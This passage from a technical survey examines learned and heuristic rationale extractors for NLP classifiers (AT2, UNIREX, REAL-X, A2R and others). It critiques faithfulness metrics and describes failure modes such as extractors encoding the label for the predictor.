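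AT2 learns its coefficients from the effects of ablations. For each ablation, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources and compares the sum with log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response. Training maximizes the correlation between these two quantities across the ablations of each example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 runs of the language model. These runs are needed only once per model.

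They evaluated AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, on tasks including news summaries and questions about long documents. One measure, similar to comprehensiveness, was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 beat gradients and average attention on both measures, and performed about as well as separate regressions that used many ablations. These results held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

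Training on general instructions worked nearly as well as training on the task itself, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for sentences. Scoring a response took less than half the time of one forward pass, while the separate regressions needed at least 32 passes for similar quality. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard the less relevant passages in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset where most of the supplied passages are distractions. This improved the models' answers more than choosing the passages with 32-ablation regressions did.

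These results qualify the case against attention. Raw attention weights were unreliable here too, but they became useful once training had established which heads predict the effect of removing text. AT2 also has an advantage over the explainers of L2E and Yang and colleagues, because its inputs come from the task model's own computation on the text. Those explainers read the text with a separate encoder, so they can't detect when the task model processes an input unusually.

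Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training takes a lot of compute, and they claim faithfulness only in the sense of predicting ablation effects. They also note that a passage can influence an answer without being evidence that the answer is correct, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a good citation. AT2 shares the limits of its teacher. It adds up separate scores, so it can't represent two sentences that are each sufficient on their own, and both evaluation measures use the same kind of ablation that it learned to predict.

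### Training the task model to suit the heuristic

The remaining approach keeps the attribution algorithm fixed and changes the task model. Saliency-guided training (SGT; Ismail et al., 2021) adds a penalty to the task model's training. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the penalty is based on sufficiency, so it pushes the model to base its predictions on the words the attribution algorithm marks.

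UNIREX has a similar variant called AA-F, for "attribution algorithm" and "faithfulness". It penalises low comprehensiveness as well as poor sufficiency. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute IG scores for the text with the current task model.
2. Keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens as five rationales.
3. Run the task model on the full text, on each rationale alone, and on the text without each rationale.
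4. Update the task model with the ordinary task loss and the two faithfulness losses, averaged over the five lengths.

The top-k step blocks gradients here, as elsewhere in UNIREX, so the update treats the rationale as fixed and makes the model depend more on it. Because the model has changed, IG gives somewhat different scores at the next step. A word that IG overrates early in training may therefore become one the model actually uses.

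Chan and colleagues replaced the IG scores with random ones and trained the task model, BigBird, on SST in the same way. Removing the randomly chosen words then lowered the predicted probability by 0.171, compared with 0.119 for IG on a normally trained model. When the model was trained with the words that annotators had *not* marked, removing those words lowered it by 0.242. Training with IG scores gave the largest drop, 0.292, presumably because the scores contain real information about the model. Good sufficiency was harder to produce through training, and with random words it was worse than for IG on the normally trained model. A good comprehensiveness score after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the heuristic found the model's reasons, because the training can make the model rely on the chosen words.

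Like other heuristic extractors, SGT and AA-F need no gold rationales and no second network, but they can't explain a model without altering it. They also save no time when the model is in use, because the heuristic still has to run on every text. During training, the heuristic has to run at every step, so Chan and colleagues reduced IG from its usual 50 integration steps to 3 for both SGT and AA-F. The task model therefore adapts to a rough approximation of IG, and the full version might mark different words.

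Altering the model can also reduce its accuracy on new datasets much more than on the original test set. On SST, AA-F lowered accuracy only from 93.81 to 92.97 per cent. When Chan and colleagues applied the same models to Yelp and Amazon reviews without further training, the normally trained models scored 92.50 and 91.13 per cent, while the AA-F models scored 83.93 and 77.90. The AA-F results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation across three seeds of about 13 points on both datasets. Training with random words also reduced accuracy on the new reviews, to 86.27 and 81.52 per cent, which suggests that accuracy falls because the model is pushed to rely on a few words, however they are chosen.

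## Which kind reflects the model more faithfully

AA-F's explanations are more faithful by the usual metrics, which might make its loss of accuracy on new reviews acceptable. The learned extractors in UNIREX also scored better than IG. In both cases, though, the gain came mainly from retraining the task model. If the task model can't be changed, the evidence so far favours heuristics, provided they get enough computation.

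### The UNIREX results

Chan and colleagues compared heuristic and learned extractors in 2022 on five English datasets, using BigBird-Base. Each table cell gives comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better), averaged over three random seeds and five rationale lengths. In the gradient and IG columns, the extractors explain a normally trained task model. In the other three columns, the task model also trained on the faithfulness losses, and the Dual LM and Shared LM extractors learned from gold rationales.

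| Dataset | Gradient | IG, 3 steps | AA-F | Dual LM | Shared LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.142 / 0.256 | 0.119 / 0.258 | 0.292 / 0.171 | 0.319 / 0.167 | 0.302 / 0.113 |
| Movies | 0.184 / 0.107 | 0.134 / 0.219 | 0.505 / 0.122 | 0.283 / 0.216 | 0.313 / 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 0.331 / 0.352 | 0.216 / 0.378 | 0.297 / 0.286 | 0.293 / 0.321 | 0.390 / 0.424 |
| MultiRC | 0.222 / 0.120 | 0.162 / 0.222 | 0.505 / −0.071 | 0.135 / 0.165 | 0.198 / 0.171 |
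| e-SNLI | 0.313 / 0.380 | 0.308 / 0.414 | 0.330 / 0.383 | 0.335 / 0.346 | 0.353 / 0.356 |

The learned extractors beat IG in 18 of the 20 comparisons in this table. Each beat the plain gradient in only six of ten, and both lost to it on both measures on MultiRC. The gradient also beat Chan and colleagues' version of IG on both measures on all five datasets, so IG was not representative of ordinary heuristics here. Chan and colleagues had left the gradient out of their charts because they considered IG representative.

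AA-F, which uses IG as its extractor, did better than either learned extractor on Movies and MultiRC. The Movies result is uncertain because Dual LM's comprehensiveness there had a standard deviation of 0.217 across seeds. The MultiRC result is clear, since AA-F and Dual LM differed in comprehensiveness by 0.37 and the standard deviations were below 0.08. The learned extractors did better on SST and e-SNLI, but mostly by less than the variation between seeds.

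The learned extractors were also trained to agree with human annotators, but so was AA-FP, which adds a plausibility loss to AA-F and still reached 0.545 and −0.077 on MultiRC. Chan and colleagues also write that AA-FP was the most faithful of these methods in their SST experiments, but it scored 0.296 and 0.185 there, behind Dual LM and Shared LM on both measures.

### How many steps IG needs

Three steps approximate IG badly. Chan and colleagues cut the number to make AA-F's training affordable, and then used three steps for the post hoc baseline too, to keep the methods comparable in computation. That is a weaker reason, because the baseline runs only after training. In an appendix they report what more steps would have done on SST:

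| Extractor on SST | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | IG approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 3 steps | 0.119 | 0.258 | 8.07 |
| IG, 10 steps | 0.222 | 0.210 | 6.55 |
| IG, 50 steps | 0.265 | 0.199 | 2.89 |
| IG, 1,000 steps | 0.278 | 0.195 | 0.74 |
| Dual LM | 0.319 | 0.167 | |
| Shared LM | 0.302 | 0.113 | |

Increasing IG's steps from 3 to 50 closes nearly three quarters of the gap in comprehensiveness between IG and Dual LM. The remaining gap is 0.054, which is smaller than Dual LM's standard deviation of 0.090. On sufficiency, the remaining gap is 0.032, and the standard deviations are 0.040 for IG and 0.036 for Dual LM. With gaps this small, three seeds are too few to distinguish the two methods. The results do show that Shared LM has better sufficiency, since it is 0.086 ahead and varied by only 0.013.

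The appendix covers only SST, so the other four IG figures in the first table all come from the three-step version. The evidence in UNIREX that learned extractors are more faithful than IG therefore comes mostly from comparisons with a poor approximation of IG.

### The composite score

The best-known figure from UNIREX is an average advantage of 32.9 per cent over the strongest baselines. It refers to Normalized Relative Gain, the composite score from the earlier comparison of REFER with UNIREX, which rescales each metric across all the methods:

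rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

The faithfulness score is the average of the rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and it makes up a third of the composite.

This formula can rank a useless rationale above a useful one, as happened with L2E, the model that learns to imitate IG. On SST, removing L2E's words lowered the predicted probability by only 0.012, the worst comprehensiveness of any method. Keeping only its words lowered the probability by 0.009, almost the best sufficiency. The other limits on SST were 0.319 for the best comprehensiveness, 0 for the best sufficiency, and 0.342 for the worst sufficiency.

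- L2E: comprehensiveness (0.012 − 0.012) / (0.319 − 0.012) = 0, sufficiency (0.009 − 0.342) / (0 − 0.342) = 0.97, average 0.49
- IG: comprehensiveness (0.119 − 0.012) / (0.319 − 0.012) = 0.35, sufficiency (0.258 − 0.342) / (0 − 0.342) = 0.25, average 0.30

So L2E counts as more faithful than the method it imitates, although deleting its rationale barely changes the prediction. The raw figures are also strange, because if a few words are enough to reproduce a prediction, removing them should change it unless the rest of the sentence repeats the evidence. Few sentences in film reviews are that repetitive. The same pattern appears on all five datasets, so the measurement may be flawed.

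Pipelines benefit even more. Their predictor reads only the rationale, so their sufficiency is zero by construction, which guarantees them half of the faithfulness score. A2R+P, a baseline pipeline trained partly on gold rationales, answered 20.9 per cent of the CoS-E questions correctly, about what guessing among five answers would give. Its comprehensiveness was 0.001, but its faithfulness score was 0.500, higher than Dual LM's 0.492.

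Averaging the faithfulness scores over the five datasets gives 0.70 for AA-F, 0.53 for Shared LM, 0.50 for Dual LM, 0.46 for the gradient and 0.31 for three-step IG. A2R+P, the strongest baseline in the group that trains on gold rationales, averages 0.68. The learned extractors' overall lead therefore comes from the other two parts of the composite, agreement with annotators and accuracy. (For AA-FP on SST, Chan and colleagues print a faithfulness score of 0.339. Their formula gives about 0.69, which also fits the composite they report, so the printed figure is probably a misprint.)

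### Did the extractor improve, or did the model change?

UNIREX trains the task model to become less confident when the rationale is removed and to stay confident when only the rationale is left. It measures faithfulness by testing for the same two behaviors. A critic can call this circular, because a good score may only mean that training changed the task model to fit the rationale.

DLM-P is the Dual LM design without the faithfulness losses. Adding the losses raised comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 on SST and from 0.024 to 0.283 on Movies. It also improved sufficiency on SST from 0.255 to 0.167 (lower is better). In both versions the extractor learns only from gold rationales, so the losses change only the task model's training, and the gains must come from the task model.

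DLM-P is also the closest thing in UNIREX to a learned extractor explaining a normally trained model. On SST, it did about as well as the plain gradient and much worse than 50-step IG. The gradient beat it on both measures on Movies, CoS-E and MultiRC, and the two did about equally well on e-SNLI. These results make sense because DLM-P learned which words people mark and had no information about what the task model was doing.

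A good reply to the charge of circularity is that faithfulness requires only that the rationale match what the model used, whether training changed the rationale or the model. If training has made the classifier depend on "acting is superb", then a rationale with those words is faithful to the classifier that people will run. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) supports this reply with a condition it calls validity, under which a masking test is valid only if the model saw masked texts during training. An ordinary classifier has seen few texts with words removed, so its response to one is hard to interpret. By that standard, removal tests are meaningful only for the retrained models.

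The reply fails if the job is to explain a classifier already in use, since the retrained model is a different one. It can also fail for the retrained model itself. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Their method works because a rationale, the text left after removing it, and the complete text usually look different. A model that can tell them apart can behave normally on complete reviews and give whatever output scores best on fragments. A high score then describes how the model treats fragments, which users don't submit.

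Training with the UNIREX losses could have a milder form of this effect, because it rewards low confidence on leftover text. The SST ablation described in the previous section, which replaced IG's scores with other scores before training, suggests that it does. Training with random words or with the words annotators had not marked raised comprehensiveness above that of three-step IG on a normal model. Gold rationales did no better than the unmarked words, scoring 0.232 against 0.242. If the metric mainly reflected good reasons, those scores should be far apart. Sufficiency, where lower is better, did favor gold rationales, at 0.249 against 0.357 for the unmarked words, but 50-step IG on an untouched model did better than both.

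UNIREX lacks a useful control: removing random words from the retrained models' input. If random deletions also cause a large drop, the model has only become more sensitive to gaps. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, ran this control for a different kind of retraining. They made classifiers more robust to small changes in the input and pushed the models' attention towards the words that IG scored highly. They then applied ordinary attribution algorithms and evaluated them with normalized metrics, on which higher is better. On SST, IG's comprehensiveness rose from 0.26 to 0.43, while that of random scores rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. When they applied the SST classifier to IMDB reviews, IG rose from 0.28 to 0.58 and random scores fell from 0.23 to 0.19. In this case retraining did make the models depend more on the words IG marked, while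 the attribution formulas stayed the same.

Scores are also hard to compare between extractors that explain different task models, because the highest and lowest scores a rationale can achieve depend on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this with toy models. (AOPC is the average score over several rationale lengths, which UNIREX also uses.) In the earlier example of "superb" and "brilliant", if either word is enough for a positive prediction, removing one changes nothing, so no one-word rationale can have a comprehensiveness above 0. If the model needs both words, every one-word rationale scores 1. The second model's extractor therefore looks perfect and the first one's looks worthless, although neither could have scored differently. *Normalized AOPC* proposes rescaling each score by the limits of its own model, but this takes a lot of computation. Chan and colleagues compared Dual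 LM on one task model with IG on another and did not rescale. Running 50-step IG on Dual LM's own task model would have been a fairer test, but their tables don't include it.

### Faithfulness on new data

Chan and colleagues also applied their SST models to five other datasets without further training. Yelp and Amazon contain reviews, so the task stays the same. The other three involve hate speech, offensive language and irony. Each cell again gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

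| New dataset | IG, 3 steps | AA-F | Dual LM | Shared LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.069 / 0.219 | 0.138 / 0.126 | 0.265 / 0.097 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
| Amazon | 0.076 / 0.224 | 0.130 / 0.073 | 0.232 / 0.098 | 0.147 / 0.050 |
| Hate speech | 0.135 / 0.245 | 0.219 / 0.092 | 0.167 / 0.115 | 0.110 / 0.062 |
| Offensive language | 0.097 / 0.244 | 0.074 / 0.102 | 0.140 / 0.087 | 0.087 / 0.048 |
| Irony | 0.128 / 0.248 | 0.069 / 0.096 | 0.149 / 0.102 | 0.091 / 0.064 |

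This is the best evidence in UNIREX for learned extractors. Dual LM beat IG on both measures every time, while AA-F, which had done very well on Movies and MultiRC, was less consistent. The match between extractor and task model evidently extends beyond sentences like those in the training set. Chan and colleagues call Dual LM the only method whose comprehensiveness always exceeds its sufficiency, but by their own figures this is also true of Shared LM.

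How much the result means depends on the dataset. Dual LM's lead in comprehensiveness was nearly 0.2 on Yelp but 0.021 on irony, where the standard deviation was 0.052. The sentiment classifiers were also nearly useless on the three unfamiliar tasks, with F1 scores of around 10 per cent on hate speech. This doesn't invalidate the scores, because an explanation can be faithful to a bad prediction, but few people would want a rationale from such a model. The IG baseline again used three steps.

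Faithfulness scores on new data can also rise for reasons unrelated to the extractor. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT classifiers on six review datasets and tested each on its own dataset and two others. They applied five heuristics (attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, IG and DeepLIFT). In many cases the explanations scored higher for faithfulness on unfamiliar text, although the researchers had expected lower scores.

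For the classifier trained on Yelp, for example, IG's normalized comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.22 on SST and 0.24 on IMDB, while random scores gave 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. IG's lead over random scores grew only from 0.04 on Yelp to 0.05 on the other two datasets, so almost all of its apparent improvement came from the model reacting more strongly to the removal of any words. In other cases, some methods had no lead over random scores. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on grocery reviews, random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 0.27, as high as input times gradient and higher than attention or DeepLIFT. Only scaled attention beat random scores in every test, and by a wide margin in most.

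Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new data only if it beats random scores there. By that rule, the UNIREX transfer results are incomplete because they include a model *trained* with random rationales but no random deletions from the Dual LM model.

The same study tested two pipelines on classification performance. HardKuma, built on a recurrent network, was statistically indistinguishable from a recurrent network given the full text in 9 of the 12 tests on new data. For FRESH with BERT, the count was 5 of 12, and only with scaled attention or DeepLIFT as the score. A poor choice of score lowered performance sharply. On IMDB reviews, FRESH classifiers trained on SST reached an F1 of 81.8 with scaled attention and 56.3 with IG, compared with 84.3 for a model given the full text.

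### What the removal tests measure

Faithfulness scores are a poor guide to which heuristic a FRESH pipeline should use. Chrysostomou and Aletras correlated these scores with FRESH performance across the heuristics for each pair of training and test data. Only four of the correlations were statistically significant, most of them for sufficiency.

Sufficiency also may not measure how informative a rationale is, although most people read it that way. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using human-marked rationales on six datasets and four fine-tuned models of 110 to 160 million parameters, including BERT and ModernBERT. They found no link between low scores, which are supposed to indicate informative rationales, and more accurate classification, even after training that directed the models' attention to the rationales. In most tests, the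 models classified the tenth of texts with the highest (supposedly worst) sufficiency more accurately than the tenth with the lowest.

They conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the words *outside* the rationale, and they propose calling it "contextual impact". The conclusion is reasonable, but part of the evidence may simply follow from the arithmetic, because they computed sufficiency for the correct class. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, sufficiency can't exceed 0.2, whereas at 0.9 it can reach 0.9. Texts that the model classifies correctly therefore have more room for a high score. This doesn't affect their simpler observation that, on the same data with the same human rationales, BERT's average sufficiency was positive across tasks and ModernBERT's was negative overall. Sufficiency therefore depends a good deal on the model, and not on the rationale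 alone.

Negative sufficiency is suspect for a related reason. AA-F's −0.071 on MultiRC counts as better than a perfect zero, but it means the model was more confident with the rationale than with the whole passage. In the invented review, leaving out "thin" would have that effect, because "thin" counts against a positive prediction. An extractor can thus improve its sufficiency by leaving out evidence against the prediction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found negative values on clinical case descriptions for LIME and two Shapley-based methods, and attributes them to filler and distracting sentences in the full text. That may well be right for those texts, but the score doesn't show whether the omitted text was filler or counter-evidence.

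How words are removed also matters. In the same paper, replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI from 0.658 to 0.584. The Shapley-based methods and LIME still outperformed one-word deletion and random scores with either approach. So rankings of extractors on one model may be more stable than the comprehensiveness values, though they aren't always stable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, which measures how well an explanation's scores predict small changes in the model's output. The three criteria give conflicting results for the same explanations, so the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation rates best.

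### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Brinner and Zarrieß's RTP has the strongest recent results among learned extractors trained jointly with their classifiers. In the same experiments, however, post hoc heuristics were more faithful than the other networks that produce their own rationales.

*B-cos LM* (2025) converts a pre-trained model into one that is easier to explain, with about the same accuracy on most tasks. It includes the control missing from UNIREX by applying post hoc methods, among them LIME and Shapley sampling, to both the converted model and the conventional one. The converted model's own explanations were consistently more faithful than the post hoc explanations of either model. One test avoids deletion by joining text segments from different classes and checking whether an explanation for one class points to the right segment. These results strengthen the case for changing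 the model when that is an option, but the explanations come from the model's design, not from a trained extractor.

If the task model can't change, the learned extractor has to be trained after it. An amortized explainer is usually less faithful than a careful version of the heuristic it imitates. In both Yang and colleagues (2023) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the trained explainer ranked between the quick and the slow versions of KernelSHAP. *DeepFaith* (2025) reports a more favourable result for its trained explainer, which had a better average rank than every heuristic on IMDB reviews, over ten faithfulness metrics and with two kinds of classifier, and matched the best heuristic on AG News. With the recurrent classifier on IMDB, it beat IG on eight of the ten metrics, though many of the margins were small, such as 0.151 against 0.167 on a deletion test where lower is better.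 IG was slightly ahead on the other two.

Heuristics can also be unreliable on larger models. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient scores on seven generative language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, with four English datasets. When the test deleted words, 18 of the 56 combinations of score, model and dataset had a win rate below 50 per cent, which *ICE* calls anti-faithful. Most of these involved gradients, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence rather than to words that mattered to the task. The gradient's good results on BERT and BigBird therefore don't necessarily extend to larger models.

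No one appears to have repeated the UNIREX comparison on generative models. The closest result comes from AT2, the trained combination of attention heads described in the previous section, which beat gradients on generative models without changing the models themselves.

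## How a learned extractor can pass the answer to the predictor

Select-then-predict pipelines guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected words, so they seem to avoid the arguments about faithfulness scores. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this guarantee "certification of exclusion". But the extractor reads the whole text before selecting any words, so an unselected word can still affect the answer by influencing which words the predictor receives.

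Suppose an extractor has learned to classify film reviews by itself. It keeps only "the" when a review is positive and only the full stop when a review is negative. The predictor learns that "the" means positive and a full stop means negative. For the invented review from earlier, the rationale is "the" and the prediction is "positive". If the extractor classifies every review correctly, the pipeline is 100 per cent accurate. The guarantee also holds, since the predictor used no other word. But the rationale omits "superb", the word that decided the outcome.

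The usual training objective favours this code over a genuine rationale. Under Lei and colleagues' objective, both give the same prediction error, but the length penalty is λ₁ for "the" and 3λ₁ for "acting is superb".

### Why joint training allows a code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) analyses methods that train an extractor and a predictor together and penalise the number of selected features. It proves that if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under this objective selects at most one feature per input. The position of that feature encodes the label, so one selected word in a ten-word text can signal any of ten classes. When the label is uncertain, the pattern of selected words can signal probabilities instead. Ten words allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and the predictor can learn different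 class probabilities for each. Deleting unselected words, rather than masking them, hides the positions of the selected words, but the choice of word can still encode the answer.

A jointly trained extractor can also omit a feature that the prediction depends on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An extractor can use the troponin value to select the right scan and then leave the value out, because the predictor can infer it from which scan was selected. On three synthetic datasets with a feature that, like troponin, determines which other features matter, three jointly trained methods selected that feature for only 24 to 62 per cent of inputs, although it mattered for all of them.

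To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which tests the selections on a separate predictor. This predictor trains on random subsets of the input, in which each feature has a 50 per cent chance of being kept. Because the subsets are random, the choice of features reveals nothing about the label, and the predictor has to learn from the features themselves. If it received only "the" or a full stop, it could only guess the label.

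The extraction method REAL-X uses the same kind of predictor during training. The extractor learns which features help this predictor, but the predictor never trains on the extractor's selections, so the two cannot learn a shared code for the answer. The table shows results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
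| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X, the method from Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Explain*, selected a single pixel per image. Its 96 per cent accuracy came almost entirely from a code, since 11.4 per cent is close to guessing among ten digits. BASE-X uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains jointly, so the 30-point gap between them under EVAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, the three joint methods fell to between 52 and 54 per cent under EVAL-X, barely better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of these images, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08.

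None of these experiments used text, and training the evaluator on random halves may prepare it poorly for text rationales. Half of a 145-word beer review is about 72 words, while a typical rationale has about 15. The evaluator would almost never see a text that short in training, and this alone might lower its accuracy on real rationales. Training it on random subsets about as long as the rationales would be a sensible change.

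### Degenerate rationales and the complement predictor

Researchers working on text had already found such codes. Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call the problem degeneration and found cases of it in Lei and colleagues' pipeline. Their remedy was the complement predictor, the network mentioned earlier that tries to classify the text from the unselected words. A code leaves nearly all the evidence unselected, so the complement predictor does well, and the extractor incurs a penalty:

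max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

Here L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin. The penalty is zero only when L_c exceeds L_p by at least h, which means the unselected words are worse evidence than the rationale.

They tested this with LSTM networks on sentences about the appearance of beers. They also built an "introspective" extractor, which predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction when selecting words. This makes it easier for the extractor to learn a code for the label. The rationales averaged eight words, and a classifier given the full text reached 87.1 per cent.

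| Extractor | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The predictor was nearly as accurate with the introspective extractor's rationales as with the full text, but those rationales left more evidence in the unselected words than random selection did. This strongly suggests that the extractor was passing the answer in code. Adding the complement predictor removed much of the problem and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. But a predictor given only the unselected words was still right 73.6 per cent of the time, so the rationales remained far from complete.

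Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, object that a complement predictor draws evidence into the rationale but doesn't keep noise out. A rationale could contain both "superb" and a code for the answer. They describe a wider problem, rationale shift, in which a predictor is accurate on rationales but fails on complete texts. Across five versions of a pipeline trained on hotel reviews, the predictors that did better on complete texts had rationales closer to the annotators'. This suggests a quick check of whether the predictor still works on complete texts.

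Liu and colleagues' own method, DAR, checks the rationales with another predictor, which is trained on full texts and then fixed, so it cannot learn a code from the extractor. They report that DAR improves agreement with annotators by up to 8.6 per cent over earlier methods. However, the fixed predictor has never trained on fragments, a problem that random subsets are meant to solve.

### When extractor and predictor lock each other in

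A pipeline can also settle on poor rationales even when the extractor does not encode the answer in its selections. Suppose a review has two sentences and the first is better evidence, but early in training the extractor happens to select the second. The predictor learns to use only the second. If the extractor later selects the first, the predictor does badly because it has not been trained on such sentences, and training pushes the extractor back to the second. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking and illustrate it with the following losses, where lower is better.

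| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Switching gradually does not help. Let π be the probability of selecting sentence 1. The average loss is 20 − 19π with the first predictor and 2 + 8π with the second. Even with the better predictor at each π, the loss rises from 2 at π = 0 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3 before falling to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent that starts near π = 0 therefore stays there.

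Yu and colleagues prove that the pipeline objective is concave in the extractor's selection probabilities, π. This is because the average loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line in π, and taking the lowest of these lines at each π gives a concave curve, whose low points are at its ends. HardKuma and Gumbel-Softmax give the extractor better gradients, but they don't remove this concavity.

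Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through soft attention weights. Every sentence gets some weight, so this predictor can learn from sentences that the extractor rarely selects. The extractor uses the same weights as its selection scores. It learns from the attention-based predictor's loss, plus a penalty on the difference between the two predictors' outputs. After training, only the predictor that reads the selected words remains, which preserves the exclusion guarantee.

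Yu and colleagues tested A2R on beer reviews with GRUs, another kind of recurrent network. To provoke interlocking, they first trained the predictor on each review's opening sentence, which usually describes appearance, and then trained the pipeline to predict the rating for aroma or palate. After 20 rounds of training on opening sentences, Lei and colleagues' pipeline had a token F1 of 11.0 on aroma, compared with 46.3 for A2R. On palate, both had an F1 of 0.6 and nearly always selected the opening sentence. A version of A2R trained with soft attention alone also failed on palate, so the researchers suspect the cause is vanishing gradients in the predictor rather than interlocking.

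Without the misleading start, A2R improved F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate. It made no real difference on appearance, where the experiments had shown no serious interlocking. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R is not guaranteed to escape interlocking. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, make the same criticism of earlier remedies in general. Their system, GenSPP, trains the extractor and predictor separately using a genetic search, and they report better results than several competitors on one synthetic and one real benchmark. FRESH also avoids interlocking, because its predictor has no influence on the selection.

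### What the training objective rewards

Behind most of these pipelines is the maximum mutual information criterion. For a label Y and a rationale Z, mutual information is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the rationale, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The best possible predictor has a cross-entropy of H(Y | Z), so training for accurate prediction from the rationale amounts to maximising mutual information.

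Under this criterion, any association with the label raises a rationale's score, whatever its cause. With two equally common classes, the label's entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. A phrase that agrees with the label in 90 per cent of reviews provides 0.53 bits of information about it. If some quirk of the dataset made a comma agree with the label in 95 per cent of reviews, the comma would provide 0.71 bits and score higher than the phrase.

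A pipeline can also learn to select a cue that is less predictive than the real evidence. Yu and colleagues created such a cue by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of each beer review, so that the mark matched the label 70 to 80 per cent of the time. When the match was 80 per cent, Lei and colleagues' pipeline selected the sentence with the added mark in nearly every review. Its F1 fell to 3.4 on aroma and 0.6 on palate, compared with 53.2 and 43.5 for A2R.

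Even after such quirks are removed from the dataset, selection can create new ones. Suppose every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. If an extractor selects it in 80 of 100 positive reviews and 20 of 100 negative ones, then 80 per cent of the rationales with a full stop are positive. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that earlier work overlooked this. A pipeline estimates how the label relates to the rationale given the current extractor, but uses that estimate as if it described the data itself. The predictor then learns to rely on the full stop, which trains the extractor to select it even more consistently.

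In an experiment meant to demonstrate the danger, an extractor was trained only to select about 10 per cent of each beer review, with no reward for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these nearly random selections reached about 95 per cent training accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58 per cent on the same selections, so they contained little sentiment. But the first predictor did poorly on validation data, and memorisation of the training reviews could explain that pattern just as well as a correlation created by the selection. The 58 per cent may also be too low, since the full-text predictor had not trained on fragments. The experiment shows that high training accuracy is weak evidence of a good rationale.

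Liu and colleagues' remedy, A2I, trains an attacker to select words that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means a review is positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. A2I also trains the predictor to give every class equal probability on the attacker's selections, which teaches it to ignore such marks. With GRUs, A2I improved agreement with annotators in all nine tests on beer reviews, by up to 9.0 points of F1, but the experiments used a single random seed.

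Another weakness of mutual information is that it gives little reward for completing a rationale. Suppose two phrases each agree with the label 90 per cent of the time and make independent errors. Either phrase alone provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, but together they provide 0.74, so the second adds only 0.21. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, measured this effect by giving a trained predictor mixtures of gold and random words. Once about 60 per cent of the words were gold, adding more gold words reduced the loss much more slowly.

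They propose training the extractor on a different quantity, the norm (overall size) of the encoder's numerical representation of the rationale:

extractor loss = −log ‖Enc(Z)‖

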